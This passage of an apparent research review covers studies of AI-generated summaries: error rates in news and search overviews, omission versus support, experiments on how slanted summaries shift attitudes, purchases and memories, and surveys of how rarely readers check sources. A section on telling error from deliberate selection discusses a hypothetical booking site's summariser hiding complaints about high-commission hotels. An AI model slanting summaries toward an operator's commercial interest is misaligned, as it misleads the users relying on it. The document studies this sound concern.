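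Other tests have found unreliable links. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) reports on Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal who asked seven chatbots for the day's news throughout September 2025. Of the 839 links they gave him, 311 led to an article, and the summary matched the article in only 142 of those cases. In one summary, ChatGPT wrote that an incident had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas". The article mentioned no debate, and Roy knew of none.

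### Whether the errors have shrunk

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which took part in both rounds of the news study. Between December 2024 and the middle of 2025, the share of answers in its sample with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent. Missing context fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers. The comparison is rough because the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between the rounds.

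Oumi had usable overviews from both Gemini 2, in late 2025, and Gemini 3 for 158 questions. From Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of overviews with a correct answer rose from 89 to 94 per cent, a difference of about eight overviews, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 per cent.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, several newer models broadened conclusions more often than the older ones. ChatGPT-4.5 and the Claude models were exceptions. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect training is responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to careful ones. If so, more capable models will not necessarily write more careful summaries.

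According to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026), a Polish research organisation repeated the EBU study and presented similar results in January 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests that it had no newer ones.

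The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers 22 of the questions, reports that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive civic topics. But several models presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same fault in medicine, where statements lost the words that limited them. Nobody appears to have repeated their coding, or Pastorino and Moosavi's, on current models.

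### What an accuracy rate leaves out

Fact-by-fact matching normally starts from the summary and looks for each claim in the source. It can't detect omissions, because an omitted fact is not in the summary to be looked up. Finding omissions requires a second measure that starts from the source:

Support = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

Coverage = important source facts in the summary / all important source facts

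Suppose a hotel's reviews contain ten facts that would matter to most travellers, four of them complaints. The site's summary mentions the pool, the breakfast and the friendly staff. The reviews back up all three claims, so the summary's support is 3/3, and it includes three of the ten facts, so its coverage is 3/10. If it mentioned the noise, the damp and the broken lift instead, both scores would be the same.

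Support is much easier to measure than coverage, because measuring coverage requires somebody to decide which facts are important. Importance depends on the reader, since the broken lift may be a minor nuisance to one guest and rule out the hotel for another. The EBU's journalists made this judgement when they rated context. Oumi's test did not require it, because a question with one short answer leaves little important to omit. A score of 91 per cent on such questions is therefore almost no guide to how the same system would summarise 500 hotel reviews.

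### Telling error from deliberate selection

None of these studies can establish why a summary is distorted. A single summary is not enough to tell whether the cause is accident, inherited slant or deliberate selection, but a large set can help, because deliberate selection should produce distortions that consistently favour the summariser's interest.

A lopsided pattern does not by itself show manipulation. Given the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the medical conclusions and narrowed only 3. Random changes equally likely to go either way would almost never produce such a split, so something biases the model toward broader conclusions. But OpenAI has no obvious stake in whether readers think dulaglutide works, and a general tendency toward confident prose, acquired in training, explains the pattern at least as well as manipulation does.

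A better test compares cases where the summariser has more to gain with cases where it has less. Suppose a booking site earns a high commission from 100 hotels and a low one from 100 others. A researcher could list the main complaints and compliments in each hotel's reviews and count how many are missing from the site's summaries.

| Hotels | Complaints left out | Compliments left out | Difference |
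|---|---|---|---|
| High commission | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Low commission | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

Purely accidental errors should leave the difference near zero in both groups, and an inherited preference for cheerful text should make it similar in both. The difference is instead 35 points larger in the group where the site earns more, as would be expected if content were selected in the site's interest.

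But the two groups of hotels may differ in other ways. Expensive hotels might pay higher commissions and also attract pettier complaints, which a fair summary could drop. A more convincing study would follow hotels whose commission changed while their reviews stayed the same. The researcher could also give the same reviews to the same model without the site's instructions. If the complaints appeared in the new summary, the slant would have come from those instructions.

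Another sign is a slant that adapts to the reader. Both a strategic site and a helpful one should change their summaries when travellers change their habits, the helpful one to show people what they care about. But only the helpful site would include bad news that matters to the reader, such as complaints about noise for a light sleeper. Even a clear result would show only that the system serves the company's interest, not that anyone meant to deceive.

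The existing studies were not designed to test whether the framing and mistakes in machine summaries favour a particular party. Pastorino and Moosavi's label records whether a summary is framed but not whom the framing favours, and the EBU's ratings don't record who would benefit from a mistake. In Oumi's data, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources Google cited. The Decoder remarks that Google may have an incentive to prefer sources less likely to sue over the use of their content. The ranking alone can't confirm such a preference, because those sites may have more pages that match the questions. A proper test would take questions that several publishers answer equally well and check whether Google is less likely to cite the publishers that have threatened to sue.

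## Experiments on how summaries change opinions, purchases and memories

Researchers have used randomised experiments to test whether distortions in a summary change what readers think or do. Comparing the summary with its source cannot show this. The experiments randomly assign people to read different versions, so if the groups are large enough, differences in their answers come from what they read and not from who they are.

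Four experiments have tested whether summaries change opinions on health questions, ratings of products, decisions to buy, and memories of an accident. The summary changed people's answers in all four. The results differ on how much a summary still influences people once they have also seen the source.

### Opinions on health questions

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

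A fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the 12 results, with instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms.

The favourable summary for raw milk covered digestion, allergies, the immune system and nutrients but left out E. coli, bird flu and kidney failure, which all appeared in the search results on the same page. Anyone who read the whole page therefore had the same information with or without the summary. This resembles strategic representation, except that readers could see what the summary had omitted. Some search results also contained false claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards.

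Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. These are the average scores:

| Outcome | Benefit summary | No summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 3.81 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Intention to use the product | 3.59 | 3.45 | 3.10 |
| Views on policy | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.84 |

(The policy question asked about support for restrictions, which a harm summary should raise. The score fell, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.)

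To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary:

d = (average with summary − average without) / standard deviation

The benefit summaries shifted attitudes by d = 0.25, and the harm summaries shifted them by d = 0.27 in the opposite direction. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. If opinion were evenly split, it would move roughly ten in every 100 people to the other side, which is a large effect for one short text that added no information.

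The evidence is weaker for intentions and policy views. Harm summaries shifted both by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, but the shifts from benefit summaries (0.09 and 0.04) could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues report an effect on all three outcomes because their main test combines the two kinds of summary. They chose this test after registering their original plan.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a summary from the effect of repetition. Someone who saw the benefit summary read about the benefits twice and the harms once, so a page that repeated the four favourable results without calling them a summary might have had a similar effect. Including a balanced summary as another comparison would have helped show whether summaries influence people even when they aren't slanted.

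Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the issue and on people who trusted AI more. Both patterns are plausible, but the analyses were exploratory, and some of the results that Xu and colleagues counted as "marginally" significant would arise by chance about one time in seven. Participants also rated their familiarity with the issue after reading the page, which may have affected the rating.

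### Anchoring and the order of reading

Search engines and shops usually put the generated summary first. This may increase its influence through anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical guess was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

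The number on the wheel should have had no influence because it was irrelevant, but a summary is relevant, so a sensible reader should let it influence her somewhat. Anchoring is a problem only if the summary influences her more because she read it first. Primacy is a related effect in which people remember best what they read first and base their decisions on it.

Xu and colleagues found that a summary's position had a small effect on attitudes. Attitudes averaged 2.92 with a harm summary at the top of the page and 3.17 with one in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. People may look at a highlighted box first wherever it appears, so moving it down the page is a weak test of anchoring.

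In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) controlled the order in which people read summaries and reviews. They asked 278 Americans to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. Participants saw each product's Amazon description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then whichever of the two they had not yet seen. After each stage, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

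The researchers took summaries from Amazon and edited each into a favourable and an unfavourable version. One camera, for example, was described as having fast autofocus and a long battery life in one version, and slow autofocus and a poor battery in the other. The reviews were genuine, with two five-star and two four-star reviews in a favourable set and two one-star and two two-star reviews in an unfavourable set.

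Wang and colleagues measured the influence of each text as follows:

Influence = (rating after − rating before) × V

V is +1 for a favourable text and −1 for an unfavourable one. If someone lowers her rating from 4 to 2 after reading an unfavourable summary, the summary's influence is 2. If she raises it to 5 instead, the influence is −1.

On average, a summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points in its own direction. The average conceals large differences, which one can calculate from the coefficients of the researchers' model:

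| Summary | Influence if read before the reviews | Influence if read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Unfavourable | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Both kinds of summary had about twice as much influence when they came first. Reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Unfavourable summaries changed people's ratings four to five times as much as favourable ones. Part of this difference may come from the scale. Amazon product descriptions are sales copy, so many participants probably began with a good opinion, and a rating of 4 can rise by only one point but fall by three. Still, earlier research on customer reviews also found that negative reviews have more effect than positive ones.

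A shop therefore has more to gain by softening complaints than by adding praise. The researchers set the tone in this experiment, so the results don't show whether Amazon softens complaints.

The effect of order doesn't prove anchoring either. A reasonable person usually changes her mind less after the second text than after the first, because she knows more by then. This can't be the whole explanation, since the reviews were no less influential when they came second. A cleaner test would compare the final ratings of people who had read the same two conflicting texts in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues instead report how much people's ratings changed after each text.

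### When the summary and the reviews conflict

Contrary to their expectation, Wang and colleagues found that people sided with the reviews when the summary contradicted them. In these cases, the reviews moved attitudes by 0.69 points more than the summary did. When the two texts agreed, their influence on attitudes differed by only 0.10 points, which could be due to chance.

Many people ignored the summary. In cases of conflict, 46 per cent of attitude ratings did not change after the summary, compared with 23 per cent after the reviews. Some participants distrusted the summary because AI wrote it, and one wrote "I listen to people over AI."

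The reviews were also more vivid than the summary. One customer described a camera that failed during a photo shoot, forcing her to refund her client. The summary contained only general remarks about reliability. A summary that quoted such a story might have done better against the reviews, and dull reviews might have done worse.

Trusting the reviews over the summary can be a mistake, because a faithful summary of 500 reviews contains far more evidence about the product than four reviews do. Participants could not tell whether the summary was faithful, so it made sense to be cautious. But a shop that controls which four reviews appear first could mislead the same cautious customer with genuine reviews.

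The conflict was also unusually stark, since all four reviews agreed and every sentence of the summary contradicted them. Real summaries tend to be more measured. Participants noticed that something was wrong. They said they had enough information to decide in 89 per cent of cases when the texts agreed, and in 81 per cent when they conflicted. Those who had seen only positive reviews often wanted negative ones, and vice versa.

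### Purchases after a summary turned criticism into praise

The most widely reported figure comes from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). Its published abstract states that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a generated summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product in 52 per cent of cases after reading an original review and in 84 per cent after reading a summary, a relative increase of about 60 per cent.

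Alessa and colleagues chose summaries with extreme changes of tone. In a reply to peer reviewers, they explain that they used only cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The experiment therefore measured the effect of wrongly making a review sound positive, not the effect of summaries in general.

It is still useful to know that this effect is large. People who read the summary could not see the review, so they had no way to discover the mistake. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more for the same product. A faithful summary of the same reviews would have been a better comparison, because a short, tidy text may be more persuasive than a long, rambling one with the same tone.

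The statistical evidence is probably weaker than it looks. The reported test result (χ² = 78) implies roughly 660 decisions if the two groups were about equal in size, or nine or ten per person. A standard test of this kind treats all the decisions as independent, but one person's decisions tend to be alike, since some people say yes to nearly everything. The 32-point difference probably reflects a real effect, but 70 people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

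### How often a summary changes the tone of a review

The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, appeared in July 2025 without a purchase test. The researchers added one after a reviewer objected that they had never shown that changes in the text affect anyone's decisions.

What the first version does contain is a detailed measurement of the texts. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then classified every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The rate of framing change is the share of cases in which the two labels differ:

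φ = (number of summaries whose label differs from the source's) / (number of summaries)

The average rose from 21.86 per cent in July to 26.42 per cent in the published version because the researchers had added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the tone more often. In interviews, for example, the newer models changed it in 46 and 42 per cent of cases, compared with 22 to 26 per cent for the original four.

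For the Amazon reviews, the first version also records the direction of each change. The table gives percentages of all the reviews each model summarised.

| Model | Became positive | Stopped being positive | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.0% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8% | 23.0% | 7.7% |

The purchase test used wrongly positive summaries, which make up only about four in 100. Summaries that toned down praise were nearly twice as common for three of the models, and six times as common for Phi-3-mini. If only the wrongly positive summaries affected purchases, and each had the effect found in the experiment, purchases would rise by about 1.3 percentage points. Summaries that toned down praise would presumably reduce purchases, but nobody has measured by how much, so the net effect could be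 negative.

This average understates the risk for someone looking at a bad product. Suppose 80 of every 100 reviews are positive and four summaries are wrongly positive. Those four come from the 20 reviews that were not positive, so a reader who relies on summaries for warnings would miss one in five.

Some of the recorded changes are surely classification errors. When the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, the classifier, on 500 reviews, its classification matched the customer's star rating 92 per cent of the time. If it misclassified 8 per cent of all reviews and summaries, independently for each text, these errors alone would produce apparent changes in about 15 per cent of cases. The recorded rates of change on the Amazon reviews were 14.5 to 16 per cent for three of the four models. The errors are probably not independent, however, because a review that is hard to classify is likely to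 have a summary that is hard to classify too.

Other summaries that the classifier labelled differently from the original review are arguably good. In the paper's example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by saying that he is returning it. The classifier labelled his review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary mentions the apps, the faults and the return, and most readers would want to know about the return.

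Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries favour the beginning of a text. They split each source into thirds and calculated how similar each third was to the summary, using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. The paper's first version reported that 5.94 per cent of summaries were biased, and the published version reported 10.12 per cent. Reviewers criticised the threshold as arbitrary, and a summary may favour the opening because the writer put the most important points there. But a model that concentrates on the opening can miss a complaint that comes after several paragraphs of praise.

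Attempts to fix one distortion often made another worse. Telling Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and keep the tone of the text left framing changes in the Amazon reviews about the same (15.2 per cent, up from 14.5), but increased the share of summaries that favoured the beginning from 7.0 to 22.9 per cent. The best method for framing lowered the rate only to 13.6 per cent, and it did so by making the model less likely to use negative words, which could hide complaints that readers want to see.

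None of these figures measures how often the models invented facts. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the models hallucinated 60 per cent of the time when asked about the products, but that figure comes from a separate test in which models judged whether news items were true.

### Memories of an accident

A summary can also change what people remember of something they saw themselves. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), a paper on AI-edited images, describes the classic evidence for this. The psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The answers depended on whether the question used a verb such as "smashed" or a milder one such as "contacted".

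Researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington tested machine summaries in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). Their 328 participants watched an animated video of an accident involving a car and a pedestrian, and read a summary of it. The National reports that 83.6 per cent of those who read accurate information answered correctly, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who read a misleading summary.

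The 39-point gap combines the harm from the misleading summary with any help from the accurate one. Someone who was looking at the car when the pedestrian stepped out could learn what she had missed from an accurate summary. The misleading summary therefore probably lowered performance by less than 39 points compared with no summary.

A wrong answer can also have causes other than a false memory. One participant may now remember something that did not happen, another may never have noticed the detail and repeated the summary, and a third may remember correctly but trust the summary over their own memory. These differences matter to a psychologist, but a police officer taking a statement would get the same wrong answer from all three.

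The researchers also checked how well ChatGPT and Gemini summarised the material. Across all the models and instructions they tried, the summaries omitted 51.6 per cent of the central details on average. Yael Eiger, who helped lead the study, worries that police departments may be using such tools to summarise video without rigorous testing.

The omission rate describes what summaries leave out, but the memory result compares accurate information with misleading information, so it doesn't measure the effect of omissions. An omission may damage memory less than a false statement, since it gives people nothing wrong to remember. It could also make them less likely to recall the missing detail, because reading the summary reinforces their memory of everything else.

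### Discussions that look balanced

Summaries that omit how common each view is can mislead people about what others think. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Narratives and Perspectives*, an experiment on summaries of social media discussions. According to Wang and colleagues, the summaries led people to see polarised discussions as balanced.

Suppose 80 of 100 commenters angrily reject a plan for a new road and 20 support it. A summary might read, "Commenters disagreed about the plan, with some worried about noise and others hoping for less traffic." The summary is true, but the reader can't tell that opponents outnumber supporters four to one, or that the opponents are angry.

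The obvious remedy, stating how many people hold each view, can itself change opinions. Govers and colleagues found that showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made people more likely to conform to the majority. Designers therefore have to choose between hiding the distribution of opinion and influencing readers by showing it. Showing it at least gives readers accurate information, although people who comment on a post may not be typical of the public.

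### Whether readers notice the influence

About a fifth of Xu and colleagues' participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether their page had contained an AI summary. Excluding them hardly changed the results, so even people who knew they had seen a summary moved towards what it said.

In the memory study, labeling the summary as AI-generated gave no significant protection. With 328 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected the effect of a label that reliably made people wary.

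Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they were. In about 28 per cent of cases, the summary influenced a participant more than the reviews did, but the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mismatch occurred in about 5 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of summaries.

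This is suggestive, but helpfulness and influence are not the same. A customer whose mind was already changed by the summary may reasonably say that the reviews helped her more because they confirmed it. Participants also ranked the reviews above the summary about 84 per cent of the time, so most mismatches were bound to go in that direction. The analysis was not part of the registered plan. Asking participants which text had changed their rating would be a better test.

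### When a summary outweighs its source

In Wang and colleagues' study, participants sided with the source when it contradicted the summary. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study moved towards the summary's position, even though the page also contained the other side. In the memory study, more than half of those who read a misleading summary gave a wrong answer about a video they had seen.

Differences between the sources may explain this. The four reviews in Wang and colleagues' study all agreed, so anyone who read them came away with a clear verdict. Xu and colleagues' search results were evenly divided, so a reader who was unsure what to make of them could adopt the summary's verdict. The video was clear enough, but participants had to answer questions about it from memory.

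If this is right, a summary has the most influence when its source is long, contradictory or no longer at hand, which is also when people most want one. But no experiment has varied these conditions directly, and the differences in subject matter could also explain the results. For example, people's opinions of a camera may be harder to change than their memories of which way a car turned.

The experiments also differ in how much of the source people read. Wang and colleagues showed everyone the reviews. Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment could skim the results, and those who read a summary in Alessa and colleagues' purchase test never saw the review. Reviews can correct a misleading summary only for customers who read them, so Wang and colleagues' result is the most favourable case. It also somewhat supports reading the source first as a safeguard.

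### Stated intentions and single exposures

None of these experiments tested whether a summary led people to actually buy a product or drink raw milk. Stated intentions are weaker evidence, because people often fail to do what they say they will. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, stated intentions changed less than attitudes did, and actual behaviour may well change even less. The memory study avoids this problem because it measured whether people answered correctly.

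Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. Abeer Alessa, the first author of the purchase study, suggests that the impact could be much more extreme when more is at stake. But someone choosing a surgeon has more reason to check the source than someone choosing a headlamp for a researcher. Wang and colleagues had people shop for a friend so that their own budgets and tastes wouldn't affect the decision, which also removed much of their reason to be careful.

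The experiments also measured people's answers within minutes of reading. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants finished everything in under five minutes. An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation might vanish by the next day, or it might grow if people read summaries with the same slant every day for a year. Readers might also learn from bad purchases to trust the summaries less, but only if they connect a disappointing camera with a summary they read weeks earlier.

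In all four experiments, people read fixed texts and could not ask questions, so the results may not apply to conversations in which an assistant adapts to the user, such as those in experiments with sponsored products.

An online shop could fill several of these gaps with its own records. It could show generated summaries to a random half of its customers for six months, then compare what the two groups bought and returned. If customers who saw summaries bought more and also returned more, the summaries would have raised sales partly by leading people to buy things they did not want.

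## Evidence on how far people rely on summaries and how often they check

Many people now read machine summaries, but very few open the sources. This doesn't prove that people rely too much on summaries, because a short answer is often all they need.

### What people say they do

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 60 per cent read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30 per cent do not, and 10 per cent are unsure. According to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 72 per cent of adults under 30 read them, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

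The question was whether people ever read these summaries, so the answers don't distinguish somebody who glanced at one last year from somebody who reads ten a day. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 45 per cent said they came across the summaries often or extremely often.

People who get news from chatbots do not always believe it. In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at Oxford, 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4 per cent regularly click through to the original sources. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Americans who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate,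 and only 24 per cent found it easy to tell what was true.

Interviews give a better idea of how people decide whether to check. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes 53 interviews for the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) with people in India and the United States who followed the news and used chatbots at least weekly. Many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators with little bias. Others, in both countries, worried about bias. Neither group knew much about how chatbots work.

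CNTI's interviewees tended to treat links as a sign that an answer was accurate, and rarely opened them. They trusted a chatbot's account of what a newspaper had published if they trusted the newspaper. They usually checked only when an answer surprised them or when a lot was at stake, such as their legal rights. Checking surprising answers is a poor way to catch omissions, because an answer that leaves something out rarely looks suspicious.

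CNTI chose interviewees for variety and deliberately gave no percentages, so the interviews can't show how common any of these habits are.

### What people do after a search

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center record the web pages they visited. Pew then reran each of their 68,879 Google searches to see whether it produced a summary, and 18 per cent did. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports what people did after searching. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

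| Next step, per 100 visits to a results page | With a summary | Without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8 | 15 |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1 | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26 | 16 |
| Searched again or went to another site | 65 | 69 |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when there was a summary, and that they very rarely clicked on the cited sources. The paper makes no causal claim because its data are observational, and the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word but for only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Somebody who asks how many ounces are in a pound may need only a number, and so might not click on a result even without a summary, whereas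 somebody who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website.

The figures probably undercount clicks. Pew reran the searches between one and seven weeks after people had made them, so a click on a link that had since disappeared from the page would look like a visit to an unrelated site. Pew also recorded only the first three links in each summary. The true figure could therefore be somewhat higher than 1 per cent, but hardly high enough to make checking common.

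A larger problem is that clicking is not the same as checking. Some people click because they want to read more, and others check without clicking, for example by asking a second chatbot the same question, as several of CNTI's interviewees did. The people who ended their session are the closest match to those who accepted the answer and stopped, but they also include anybody who gave up. The records would be much more informative if the searches were sorted by how much harm a mistake could do. If people opened the source no more often for a child's dose of medicine than for an actor's age, that would be good evidence of over-reliance.

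Newer figures are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by SparkToro, a marketing research company, which found that up to 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026, with or without summaries, ended without a click to a website. Another company, Seer Interactive, found that clicks on ordinary results fell by 41 per cent in a year even for searches that had no AI summary, so something else must also be reducing clicks. Google disputes such reports, and its head of search said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks was "relatively stable".

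The same article describes a longer-term study in which Nicolas Padilla and three other marketing researchers followed 2,041 people who began using chatbots every week during the tools' first year. For about five months, they searched the web as much as before. Then their searches fell, eventually by 21.7 per cent, and searches phrased as questions fell sharply. Padilla and his colleagues suggest that people spent the first months learning which questions a chatbot answers well, and only then stopped double-checking its answers.

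If they are right, people stopped checking at a time when chatbots' answers still often contained made-up facts. But a fall in searches is indirect evidence, since the early searches may have been unrelated to the chatbot's answers. Chatbots also don't necessarily narrow what people read. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied browsing outside the chatbot, and its findings are consistent with chatbot users exploring more of the web.

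### Learning from a summary or from links

Unlike studies of browsing records, experiments can control how people get their information. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, professors of marketing, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). They asked people to learn about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then write advice for someone else.

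*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experimental designs. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and used either Google or ChatGPT to find out how. People who used ChatGPT might have received worse information, so the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same material, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews, so the company was the same for both groups.

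The people who read summaries spent less time learning and said they had learnt fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like other people's. These differences appeared even when the underlying facts were the same, so they can't all be due to errors or gaps in the summaries.

Participants' reports of their own learning are weak evidence, but Melumad and Yun also had other people judge the advice participants wrote. According to infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, 1,501 evaluators who did not know how the writers had done their research found the advice from those who had read summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy. They were also less willing to follow it.

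Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports on an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which ChatGPT gave about 800 people links to its sources. Only about one in four opened any. That is far more than Pew's 1 per cent, but Pew counted visits to a results page, most of them probably for some small purpose, while Melumad and Yun counted people whose whole task was to learn about a subject.

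Someone who reads several websites compares sources even when she isn't trying to check anything. If one gardener recommends planting in April and another in June, she sees that they disagree. A summary can give her a single date without mentioning the disagreement.

Shallower knowledge is not necessarily wrong, however. Part of the difference may also come from reading time, since people who read for longer usually learn more. The participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to go beyond the summary. For someone who only wants to know when to plant tomatoes, the time saved could easily matter more than the lost depth.

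Education studies are also more favourable. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on how to use language models responsibly, describes four large reviews from 2025 that found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge among people who used the models. Students may use a chatbot for practice and feedback, which differs from reading one summary and writing down what they remember.

### Questions the model got wrong

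Someone who follows good advice may be deferring blindly or may have correctly judged it to be good. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) separated the two by choosing questions that their model almost always got wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because such details rarely appear in the text models learn from.

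In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six of these questions and could always decline to answer. Only some could get the model's advice. In Study 1a, they could consult the model live. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b replaced it with wrong answers it had given earlier. Participants in Studies 1a to 3 chose whether to see the advice, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically, much as a search summary does.

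In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of questions that people declined to answer.

| Study | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | 44 | 3 | – | – |
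| 2 | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

Across all groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2 per cent. Only Study 2 measured confidence. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

The fall in "I don't know" answers is less alarming than it looks. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, it makes sense to try even a doubtful tip. When the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, it makes sense to answer if one is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was usually reasonable given how confident they were, but they were too confident.

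The fall in accuracy is more serious. On balance, the wrong advice replaced an answer that would have been right in about 18 of every 100 questions. In Study 4, participants with money at stake and AI advice on the screen got 14 per cent of questions right and 79 per cent wrong, which works out to a loss of 6.5 cents per question. Without AI, they would have lost less than one cent per question.

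These results measure deference, which is only one part of the harm that bad advice does in everyday life:

Expected harm = Pr(advice is wrong) × Pr(user follows it, if wrong) × loss from the mistake

Marcoccia and colleagues set the first probability close to 1 so that they could study the second. Suppose the same people faced 100 questions of which the model got 90 right. If they answered 85 per cent of those correctly with its help, and 9.2 per cent of the other ten, they would get about 77 right. On their own they would get about 27 or 28, so the deference that sharply lowered their scores in the experiment would nearly triple them here.

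It's also debatable whether the participants relied on the model more than they should have, given what they knew. Nobody told them which model it was or that it was bad at film details. When the researchers tried three newer models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models could reasonably have expected better advice.

But some of the reliance was avoidable. In Study 3, putting money at stake reduced how often people asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six, and raised their accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent. The advice itself was no better, so people must have had doubts that they acted on only when mistakes cost them money. A few cents did not remove most of the effect, and nobody knows whether larger sums would. The researchers also didn't record whether people checked the advice elsewhere. According to IBM's interview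 with Capraro, the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

The researchers also did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. People might defer even more to a model with a good record, which would make its rare mistakes the hardest to catch.

### Time saved and good advice ignored

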